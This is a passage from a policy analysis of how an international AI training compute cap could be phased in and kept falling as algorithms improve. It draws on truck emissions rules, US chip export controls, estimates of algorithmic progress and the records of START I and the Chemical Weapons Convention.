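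The earlier standard produced a similar dispute. In a court settlement over engines that emitted too much at certain speeds, engine makers had agreed to meet the 2004 limits in October 2002. In June 2002 Automotive Fleet (2002) reported an "explosion of orders" from trucking companies, which expected the new engines to cost $3,000 to $5,000 more, burn more fuel and perhaps break down more often. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied American and Canadian truck production from 1992 to 2003 and found that it rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the deadline. They controlled for GDP, fuel prices, truck prices, the season and a steady trend, but did not study what happened afterwards.

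| Study | Deadline | What it measures | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Bausell | October 2002 | US and Canadian production | up 20–23% for 6 months | not studied |
| Freeman and colleagues | October 2002 | US sales and production, all heavy trucks | below expectation | below expectation |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | July 2007 | US sales, Class 8 | about 4,450 a month above expectation for 7 months | about 5,200 a month below |
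| Freeman and colleagues | January 2007 | US sales, Class 8 | up 45% for 12 months | down 23% for 12 months |

The two results for 2002 are less contradictory than they look because the truck market was weak that year. A rush in a weak market can lift sales above those of the previous months while leaving them below those of a normal year. Freeman and colleagues' comparison with cars would miss such a rush.

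### Smaller steps and smaller rushes

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no spikes as strong around the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards. They point out that the 2007 standard cost the most to meet and required equipment that trucking companies did not know or trust. They advise regulators to phase standards in, or to give credit for early compliance, so that the price does not jump on a single day.

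EPA did phase in part of the 2007 standard. From 2007 to 2009, half of new engines had to meet the limit of 0.2 on nitrogen oxides, and manufacturers could average across engines. According to Freeman and colleagues, most manufacturers built all their engines to about 1.2, halfway between the old limit and the new one. When the full limit took effect in 2010, these manufacturers had to add a new treatment system that needs its own fluid and cuts the engine's power when the fluid runs out.

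Neither study found a rush to buy trucks before that second step, even though it was a large technical change. Sales were 24 percent below expectation both before and after January 2010. But few trucking companies had money for early purchases so soon after the financial crisis, which makes this poor evidence that phasing in a standard prevents a rush.

The greenhouse gas limits of 2014 are a better test of what drives buyers. Trucks that met them burned less fuel, so waiting cost buyers little and might even save them money. Freeman and colleagues found no rush to buy early, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had predicted none before the next greenhouse gas limits. By contrast, Vieth, an analyst at ACT Research, told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that profitable trucking companies would buy ahead of EPA's emissions limits for 2027 trucks, which could raise prices by $20,000 to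 $25,000. A strict rule causes little early buying when the product that meets it is nearly as good for the buyer.

Buying early also costs money, since a company must retire a working truck or leave a new one idle. This corresponds to the fixed cost F in the earlier derivation, which keeps developers from rushing when a step is small enough. A compute cap may be harder to divide into such small steps, because a developer cannot pay extra to train above a cap, whereas each truck standard made a new truck somewhat more expensive.

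Owners also respond to a standard by keeping old trucks longer. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared EPA's forecasts for the 2007 rules with outcomes by 2022. EPA had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons, partly because owners scrapped old trucks more slowly than it had assumed. The error is small next to the 2.6 million tons a year that EPA expected the rules to save. A grandfathered AI model, however, never wears out as a truck engine does.

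### The rounds of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The first restrictions came without warning for the companies most affected, Nvidia and its competitor AMD, which received notices in late August 2022 limiting exports of their best chips. BIS issued the general rule on 7 October (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected Chinese sales that quarter were at risk.

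Nvidia then made slower versions of its chips that stayed under the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of these chips, partly from fear of further controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. In October BIS tightened the limits to cover the slower chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives 17 November as the date for the new restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and buyers of AI chips expected the same deadline. But on 23 October, six days after BIS released the rules, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its main data centre chips applied immediately.

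Shortening the notice period probably mattered a lot. Four fifths of the reported order was due in 2024, so it could not have arrived by mid-November anyway, but Nvidia might have used the remaining weeks to rush other deliveries. Still, some companies had already stockpiled enough chips. Tencent told investors that November that its supply would last for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model.

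The next round of rules, on 2 December 2024, put 140 more organisations on a list of restricted buyers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Four months earlier, Reuters had reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling this memory from Samsung because they expected limits. Reuters also reported that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from the memory.

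In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules, and again gave no notice. The Information had reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

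| Round | Notice | Reported Chinese buying beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022, best AI chips | none for Nvidia and AMD | about $400 million expected that quarter |
| October 2023, slower versions for China | one month, cut to six days for Nvidia | $5 billion ordered by August |
| December 2024, memory and chipmaking | at most four weeks | stockpiling of Samsung memory from early 2024 |
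| April 2025, H20 | none | at least $16 billion ordered in three months |
| November 2026, renting chips abroad | three days, with 90 days to cut off access | too early to tell |

### The year without a rule

One round had a long notice period and never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes a rule that BIS published on 13 January 2025 to license AI chips worldwide, which companies had to follow from 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

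Quartz (2026) reports that the withdrawal arguably let Chinese companies buy advanced chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, until BIS issued guidance at the end of May 2026 that the licence requirement applied to such purchases. BIS described this as a clarification of rules in place since 2023. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody outside the companies knows how many chips they bought between the withdrawal and the guidance.

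The guidance let them keep the chips they had bought. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it does not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips, until BIS decides otherwise. This is the same grandfathering as in the truck rule, applied to a year-long gap. If a treaty cap lapsed or went unenforced for a year in the middle of a phase-down, developers could train large models during that year and, under similar grandfathering, keep them after the cap resumed.

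The limits have also loosened. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A buyer in 2023 who expected the limits only to tighten would have been wrong but lost little, because chips bought early were useful in the meantime.

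### Renting chips before the deadline

Chinese companies can also train models on chips in data centres abroad without owning them. In November 2026 BIS moved to close this route too. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and adds licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

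The industry had expected part of this. A bill to extend the controls to remote access had already passed the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster found that other parts surprised companies.

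AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item on data from the chip research firm of that name, reports that data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Chips in transit on 19 November may arrive until 21 December. The firm counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. This suggests that companies pulled back more than they rushed to buy, although much of it may have been for capacity that would have opened after February.

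The 90 days work like a delayed cutoff for a company that already rents chips, because it can train a large model before its access ends and keep the model afterwards. A company renting 100,000 H100s, as in the earlier worked example, could complete a training run of 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, nearly the size of Grok 4's. Whether any company is doing this may not be clear until models appear in 2027.

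### Whether buyers learned to expect the next round

Chip buyers seem to have learned to expect tighter export rules. After 2022, reports of large orders or stockpiling preceded each of the next three rounds by weeks or months, even though no date had been published and buyers had only rumours and past experience to go on. Nvidia's special versions for China must have strengthened that expectation, because everyone knew that each one was designed to fall just under a limit the government could lower. Truck buyers knew the date years ahead, so they had no reason to buy early until it was close.

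But demand for AI chips was growing everywhere. Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue grew about tenfold, from $3.8 billion to $39 billion, between the quarter in which it expected $400 million of restricted sales to China and the one in which it sold $4.6 billion of H20s. Chinese purchases grew slightly more than elevenfold, or nearly eighteenfold including the $2.5 billion that Nvidia could not ship. The faster growth in China is consistent with stockpiling but doesn't prove it. Reuters linked the orders of early 2025 to the popularity of DeepSeek's models, which Chinese companies wanted to run for their customers.

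The rounds of chip export controls also give no clean comparison between notice and surprise, because the one long notice period belonged to a rule aimed largely at other countries, and BIS had already barred Chinese buyers from the best chips. The record shows that a surprise rule stops pending deliveries, though it cannot undo purchases made on a rumour. In 2023 and 2025 those deliveries were worth billions of dollars, because Nvidia needed months to fill large orders. A freeze on training runs would similarly stop any run still in progress, unless developers were allowed to finish it under the old rule.

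Surprise rules also cost companies money, and Nvidia's write-off gives an idea of how much. Truck standards need long notice because engineers must design, test and build a new engine before anyone can comply. A developer can comply with a compute cap by not starting a training run. If a run were already under way, the developer would lose the money spent on it, and it might need time to move staff and chips to other work, but neither problem justifies years of notice.

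Chinese companies' behaviour is an uncertain guide to what developers would do before an international cap. The United States restricted Chinese companies but not its own, so a Chinese company that did not buy early could expect to fall further behind every year. A treaty would bind both sides. That would remove part of the motive for buying early, since competitors would also have to stop, but it would make being ahead when everyone stops more valuable, because American companies would no longer keep advancing.

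## Why a cap must keep falling as algorithms improve

A compute cap would have to keep falling because training methods keep improving, so a fixed number of FLOP trains a more capable model every year. This would be true even if nobody tried to get around the cap. Workarounds can also lead regulators to lower a limit. Nvidia designed slower chips to fit under the American export limits of 2022, and a year later BIS lowered the limits to cover them. Governments cut CFCs and HFCs in steps partly to give companies time to adjust, but improving algorithms would require a compute cap to fall even if it began as a sudden cutoff.

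### The effective cap

The effective cap combines the limit with the state of the methods:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

C(t) is the cap in FLOP at time t, and A(t) is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has improved since the first day, so A is 1 on that day. E(t) is the training compute a developer would have needed with the first day's methods to match the best model the cap allows at time t.

If training algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the cap stays at 10^25 FLOP, then after two years the cap allows a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. That makes it nearly as loose as an initial cap of 10^26 FLOP would have been.

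Now suppose regulators cut the cap tenfold over 18 months, from 10^26 to 10^25. Methods improve by a factor of 5.2 in that time, so the effective cap falls only about twofold, to about 5 × 10^25.

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, cutting the cap by a factor of D over T years lowers the effective cap only if D is greater than g^T. A tenfold cut over 18 months lowers it as long as methods improve less than about 4.6-fold a year. To hold the effective cap level, the cap in FLOP must fall to 1/g of its size every year, which is a cut of about 9 percent a month if methods improve threefold a year.

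### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on 231 models released up to 2023. The study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. It covered only pretraining, and its estimate is now best treated as historical.

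Most newer estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 overview for Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

There are two main ways to measure how fast algorithms improve. Researchers can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this with Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from an index of benchmark results. Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used both methods and got different answers. The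 table gives the main estimates, most as Ho lists them, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (on updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
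| The same study | Direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Lines through models of equal capability | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement from the estimates above | 10× | 2× to 50× |

MIRI's range is for its overall guess of 20×. The 60× in its title is a weighted mean of the same lines that give a median of 16×, and the researcher chose the weights by judgement.

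The ranges are this wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks quickly stop being useful, which leaves only a handful of data points for each trend line. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, it would be a more than 200 million-fold improvement. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but rest on strong assumptions. One assumption in Ho's own model is that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping it could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

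Even so, almost all the estimates show algorithms improving severalfold a year. Ho's tenfold is the most reasonable central estimate, and a regulator should plan for anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

### The sums at tenfold a year

If algorithms improved tenfold a year, then after two years a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP would permit capabilities that needed 10^27 FLOP at the start. Even with the tenfold cut over 18 months, the effective cap would triple, because methods would improve 32-fold in that time. At twofold a year, the same cut would reduce the effective cap by a factor of 3.5, and at fiftyfold a year the effective cap would rise 35-fold.

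The next table applies both rates to the freeze followed by cuts from the earlier comparison of four schedules. All figures are in FLOP.

| Time | Cap | Effective cap at 3× a year | Effective cap at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Just before month 12 | 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^28 |
| Month 12 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Just before month 24 | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 10^28 |
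| Month 24 | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Month 36 | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the schedule's two tenfold cuts lower the effective cap to about an eleventh of its starting level, and it returns to that level a little over two years after the last cut. If they improve tenfold a year, the two cuts only return the effective cap to its starting level, and just before each cut it reaches ten times that level. Smaller and more frequent cuts would lower those peaks. To keep the effective cap from doubling between cuts, regulators would need to make one about every seven and a half months at threefold a year and every three and a half months at tenfold.

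A cutoff also weakens as algorithms improve. If nobody lowered the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would be equivalent to a limit of 10^27 after about six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, or after three years of tenfold gains.

Finke argued in July 2026 that a compute limit "will not pause AI development", even if it is below the compute that developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. The formula gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap fixed at the frontier removes about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they improve tenfold, it removes about 40 percent. Finke suggests that an agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when to raise the limit. In that time, the effective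 compute allowed under a fixed cap would grow 243-fold at the slower rate of improvement and 100,000-fold at the faster one.

### Whether the pace would hold under a cap

These calculations assume that past rates of progress would continue under a cap, but a cap might change the rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from scaling up. Some methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. As companies train larger models, such methods look like a steady stream of inventions, although two of them may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023.

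If that is right, A(t) would grow more slowly once runs stopped growing, and a falling cap would lose some of the efficiency already gained. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects little distortion in companies' own figures, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. Ho adds that much of the progress probably comes from better data, which a cap would not obviously slow. As noted earlier, even a limit as low as GPT-2's compute would have ruled out only about half of the past improvements in methods.

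Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If nobody may train a larger model, developers eventually run out of better teachers. Under grandfathering, however, companies that trained a very large model before the cap could still use it to teach models that fit under the limit, so their effective cap would be higher than their competitors'. A rule against using grandfathered models for training would remove this advantage, but inspectors would find it hard to enforce.

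AI itself may speed up progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. They found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, so the data don't give a new value for A(t). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment, labelled as METR's, that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research is due to compute efficiency.

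Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that it already has. Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly factor of improvement, so threefold a year would become ninefold and tenfold would become a hundredfold.

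*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025 experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Anyone who set a schedule of cuts that summer would probably have assumed a steady growth rate.

### Gains after pretraining and in use

Much recent progress has come from post-training, the training done after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A cap set between the compute used for each would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the newer and stronger model.

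Post-training methods keep improving even if a cap counts the compute they use, as the MIRI draft does. In one set of estimates that Ho lists, a single post-training innovation has typically been worth 5 to 30 times more training compute. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained the equivalent of about ten times more training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. One such advance could cancel a tenfold cut in the cap within months. A developer could also apply it to a grandfathered model, making a model trained with 10^27 FLOP equivalent to one trained with 10^28, whatever the cap for new models. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models would restrict this but not prevent it.

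Developers can also use more compute when running a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rough estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can substitute for about ten times more compute in use. By that estimate, a developer whose training limit fell tenfold could compensate by using roughly 3 to 10 times as much compute on each answer. This trade-off probably holds only over a limited range.

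The extra use would get cheaper over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen thirteenfold a year over the past five years. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) excludes both and estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price about threefold a year. At that rate, after about two years, ten times as much use would cost no more than the original amount did.

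*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that doing this on a dangerous scale may take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That offers some protection, but inspectors would have to check what models were doing as well as whether anyone was training them.

### How low a limit can go

A cap that falls as fast as algorithms improve eventually restricts ordinary work. Starting at 10^25 FLOP, it would reach 10^22 in three years if it fell tenfold a year, or in a little over six years if it fell threefold a year. Scher and colleagues chose to start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident.

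Inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller clusters. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If that threshold fell threefold a year, it would drop below a single chip after two and a half years. At tenfold a year, this would take about 14 months. Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult. They write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable and possibly infeasible. Barnett expects compute-based controls to fail at some point if methods keep improving unchecked.

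Exceptions could protect some ordinary work. The draft lets its technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. A lower cap would lead to more of these requests, so it would matter more whether officials can tell a specialised model from a general one.

### Dates, reviews and limits on research

Regulators could fix all the cuts in advance, leave them to a technical body, or try to slow the improvement in methods. Cuts fixed in advance are predictable and hard to block, since they take effect unless someone stops them, but they rely on a guess about A(t). If regulators cut the cap threefold a year while methods improve tenfold a year, the effective cap is about 11 times too high after two years, and if they cut it tenfold while methods improve threefold, it is about 11 times too low.

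Setting a cap too loose is a worse mistake than setting it too strict, because regulators can raise a strict cap later but cannot take back a dangerous model trained under a loose one. This is a reason to plan for fast algorithmic progress and relax the cap later if progress is slower, even though that would burden legitimate developers more.

A steeply falling cap would also give developers more reason to rush to train large models before it takes effect. By the earlier formula, competitors under a fixed cap catch up with a large early model through better methods, which takes about four years if that model used a hundred times the compute the cap allows. If the cap falls as fast as methods improve, they never catch up, and the grandfathered model keeps its lead for as long as its owner may use it. A falling cap therefore needs an immediate freeze and an end date for old models more than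 a fixed cap does.

A technical body could lower the cap in response to measurements. The MIRI draft would require developers to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would let inspectors track how capable models of a given size had become. But a cut by the body's head lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could restore the looser limit by withholding approval. A rule that kept each cut in force unless both countries voted to cancel it would fit the problem better. Scheduling cuts in advance and reviewing them regularly, as the Montreal Protocol does, would avoid relying on either a forecast of algorithmic progress or a vote alone.

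Another option is to cap pretraining loss (or perplexity, an equivalent measure) instead of FLOP, as Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This limit would not loosen as pretraining improved, because developers using a better method would reach it with less compute and then have to stop. However, it would not capture gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

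Comparing companies would be difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could game the measure, but would accept it as one part of a larger set of limits.

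Limits on research would directly slow the growth of A(t). If they halved the speed of progress, algorithms would improve about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold, and the tenfold cut over 18 months would again tighten the effective cap, by a factor of 1.8. The MIRI draft restricts research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, along with work on training across scattered clusters and on better AI chips. It permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery.

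Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The draft's list of approved techniques is probably the most enforceable part of this. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, it covers how developers select and generate data as well as how they train. Inspectors would see the code and data before each run, so a discovery made in secret would be of little use in a large declared run, although it could still help someone training on a small hidden cluster.

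Checking the research itself is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier methods, and suggest interviewing them, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may hide classified programmes. Once AI systems can do most of the research, tracking these specialists would achieve much less, and inspectors would have to look for research among the ordinary uses of AI.

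## Whether later steps are carried out

A cap that has to keep falling to offset better algorithms depends on governments still being willing to lower it years from now. If they agree on a phase-down from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP but stop at 10^26, the cap stays at ten times the agreed final level. An immediate cutoff has no later steps for governments to skip, but it achieves only what inspectors can enforce on its first day, and governments can still abandon it afterwards.

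### Why wary rivals move in small steps

Starting with small steps lets rivals cooperate without trusting each other. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who choose how much to cooperate each period. Cooperating makes a player worse off and benefits the other, so each would prefer to hold back while the other cooperates. The model unusually assumes that neither player can ever reduce its cooperation. Disarmament comes close to this because a complex weapon may be hard to rebuild once a country has destroyed it.

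The rule stops players from punishing cheating in the normal way, by taking back what they have conceded. They can only refuse to concede more, which hurts a cheater only if more concessions would otherwise have followed. They therefore can't start with full cooperation, because they would have nothing left to withhold.

In one of the paper's examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and a payoff one period later counts for 80 percent as much. The players do best together at level 1. If they agreed to go straight there, each would get 0.5 per period by keeping the bargain, but a player who did nothing while the other cooperated would get 1. The highest path they can sustain starts at 0.4. The paper's equation then gives 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59 for the next three periods and 0.69 for the tenth, approaching 0.8 without reaching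 it. The steps shrink because, near full cooperation, the players gain little by going further together, while each still gains noticeably by holding back.

The players lose less by going slowly if the periods are short. For a compute cap, this favours small monthly cuts over a tenfold cut once a year.

The theory fits a limit on training less well than it fits the destruction of missiles. A country that has stopped large training runs can restart them if its rival cheats, and Lockwood and Thomas note that patient players who can reverse their cooperation may cooperate fully from the start. On this reasoning, the training limit needs no steps. Steps make more sense for concessions that a country cannot take back, such as destroying chips, publishing algorithms or showing foreign inspectors the inside of a military data centre.

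A mild first limit also lets governments learn whether a rival reports honestly and lets inspectors in before much depends on it. The model leaves this out because its players know each other's payoffs and see every move. Lockwood and Thomas also mention research on trade talks, in which a first round of tariff cuts changes the economy so that countries gain less from breaking the agreement, and deeper cuts become possible. A mild compute cap might work this way if it led companies to invest in small specialised models, although HFC buyers who had stockpiled were slow to make the equivalent change.

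### What inspectors could enforce on the first day

Inspectors could begin some of their work as soon as governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips that report their own location would take longer, because manufacturers would have to build new ones or add a second processor. If the checks had to be built into the silicon, *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* gives 2028 as the earliest date, with the Nvidia generation after next.

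*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, says the two countries would need one to two years to prepare the technology for monitoring each other's data centres. The scenario's team expects the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and others can be traced through sales records.

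The untraced remainder could still be large. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a Chinese diversion effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. A commenter on the post puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the post's author adds that this leaves out the chance of detection. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, that many chips could do a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days if they were all in one place, and would take longer if they were scattered over secret sites.

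Barnett expects that states which see a prohibition coming might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity. A long notice period before the first limit gives them time to do this, so inspectors should start counting chips on the day of the announcement.

A stepped limit is easier to enforce at first than an immediate cutoff. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP that has to finish within eight months needs about 100,000 H100s, which are hard to hide, while a run of 10^25 FLOP at the same speed per chip needs only 1,000. Each tenfold cut in the limit makes the smallest cluster that inspectors must find ten times smaller, so the early steps of a phase-down roughly match what early inspection can detect. An immediate cutoff at 10^25 FLOP would leave inspectors unable to catch many small violations for a year or more, but it would still stop the companies with the largest known data centres, which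 are the ones that can train the largest models.

A government can act against its own companies without any of these mechanisms. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models without notice (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The models were back by 1 July. The episode suggests that a government can easily impose a sudden stop on a company within its reach, and may be able to lift it just as easily, but it doesn't show whether a rival state would comply.

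### START I: three dates kept

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) is the best example of rivals completing a stepped schedule. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later and left nuclear weapons in four new states, which delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 1994. The limits then fell in three phases over seven years. The table combines NTI's *START 1 Treaty*, the Aerospace Corporation (2021) copy of the treaty text and Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

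| Deadline | Missiles and heavy bombers per side | Warheads per side | Warheads on ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

Both sides finished the reductions by the last deadline and stayed within the limits for another eight years. Every six months they exchanged data on the number and location of their weapons. In the first seven years the United States carried out 335 inspections, almost one a week, and Russia 243.

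The last cut was deeper than the one before it, whereas the steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model shrink over time. The threat of withholding a next step therefore cannot explain why both sides completed the schedule. They probably wanted fewer weapons anyway, since both kept reducing after reaching the limits. AI developers are in a different position because large models are becoming more valuable to them.

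The steps that governments left for later treaties fared much worse. START II, signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,800 and 4,250 deployed warheads and then to between 3,000 and 3,500, according to NTI's *START II*, but it never entered into force. NTI also reports that talks on a START III ran from 1997 to 2000 and produced no agreement, and that the Moscow Treaty of 2002 set lower limits but included no means of checking them. START I lapsed in 2009 because the two governments chose to negotiate a replacement, New START, rather than extend it. New START held until a suspension in 2023 and expired in 2026.

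It seems safest for the first compute treaty to include every step down to the final cap. An agreement that froze training at today's frontier and promised talks on lower limits would depend on the kind of follow-up that failed after START I.

START I is also an unusually well-inspected treaty. A 2026 Uppsala University review of 80 years of arms control found that nearly 40 percent of agreements have no oversight, and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years.

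### The Chemical Weapons Convention: dates missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, also set a stepped schedule. Countries that declared stocks had to destroy 20 percent of them within five years, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. By the final deadline in April 2007, they had destroyed only about a quarter of the total, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011).

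The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. In December 2006 the member states granted extensions to five of the six countries with stocks, according to *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006), published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. South Korea got until the end of 2008, India until April 2009 and Libya until the end of 2010. Russia and the United States got until 29 April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed. Libya, Russia and the United States then told the OPCW that they would miss the 2012 deadline too. By 2011 Russia expected to finish at the end of 2015 and the United States in 2021, fourteen years after the original deadline.

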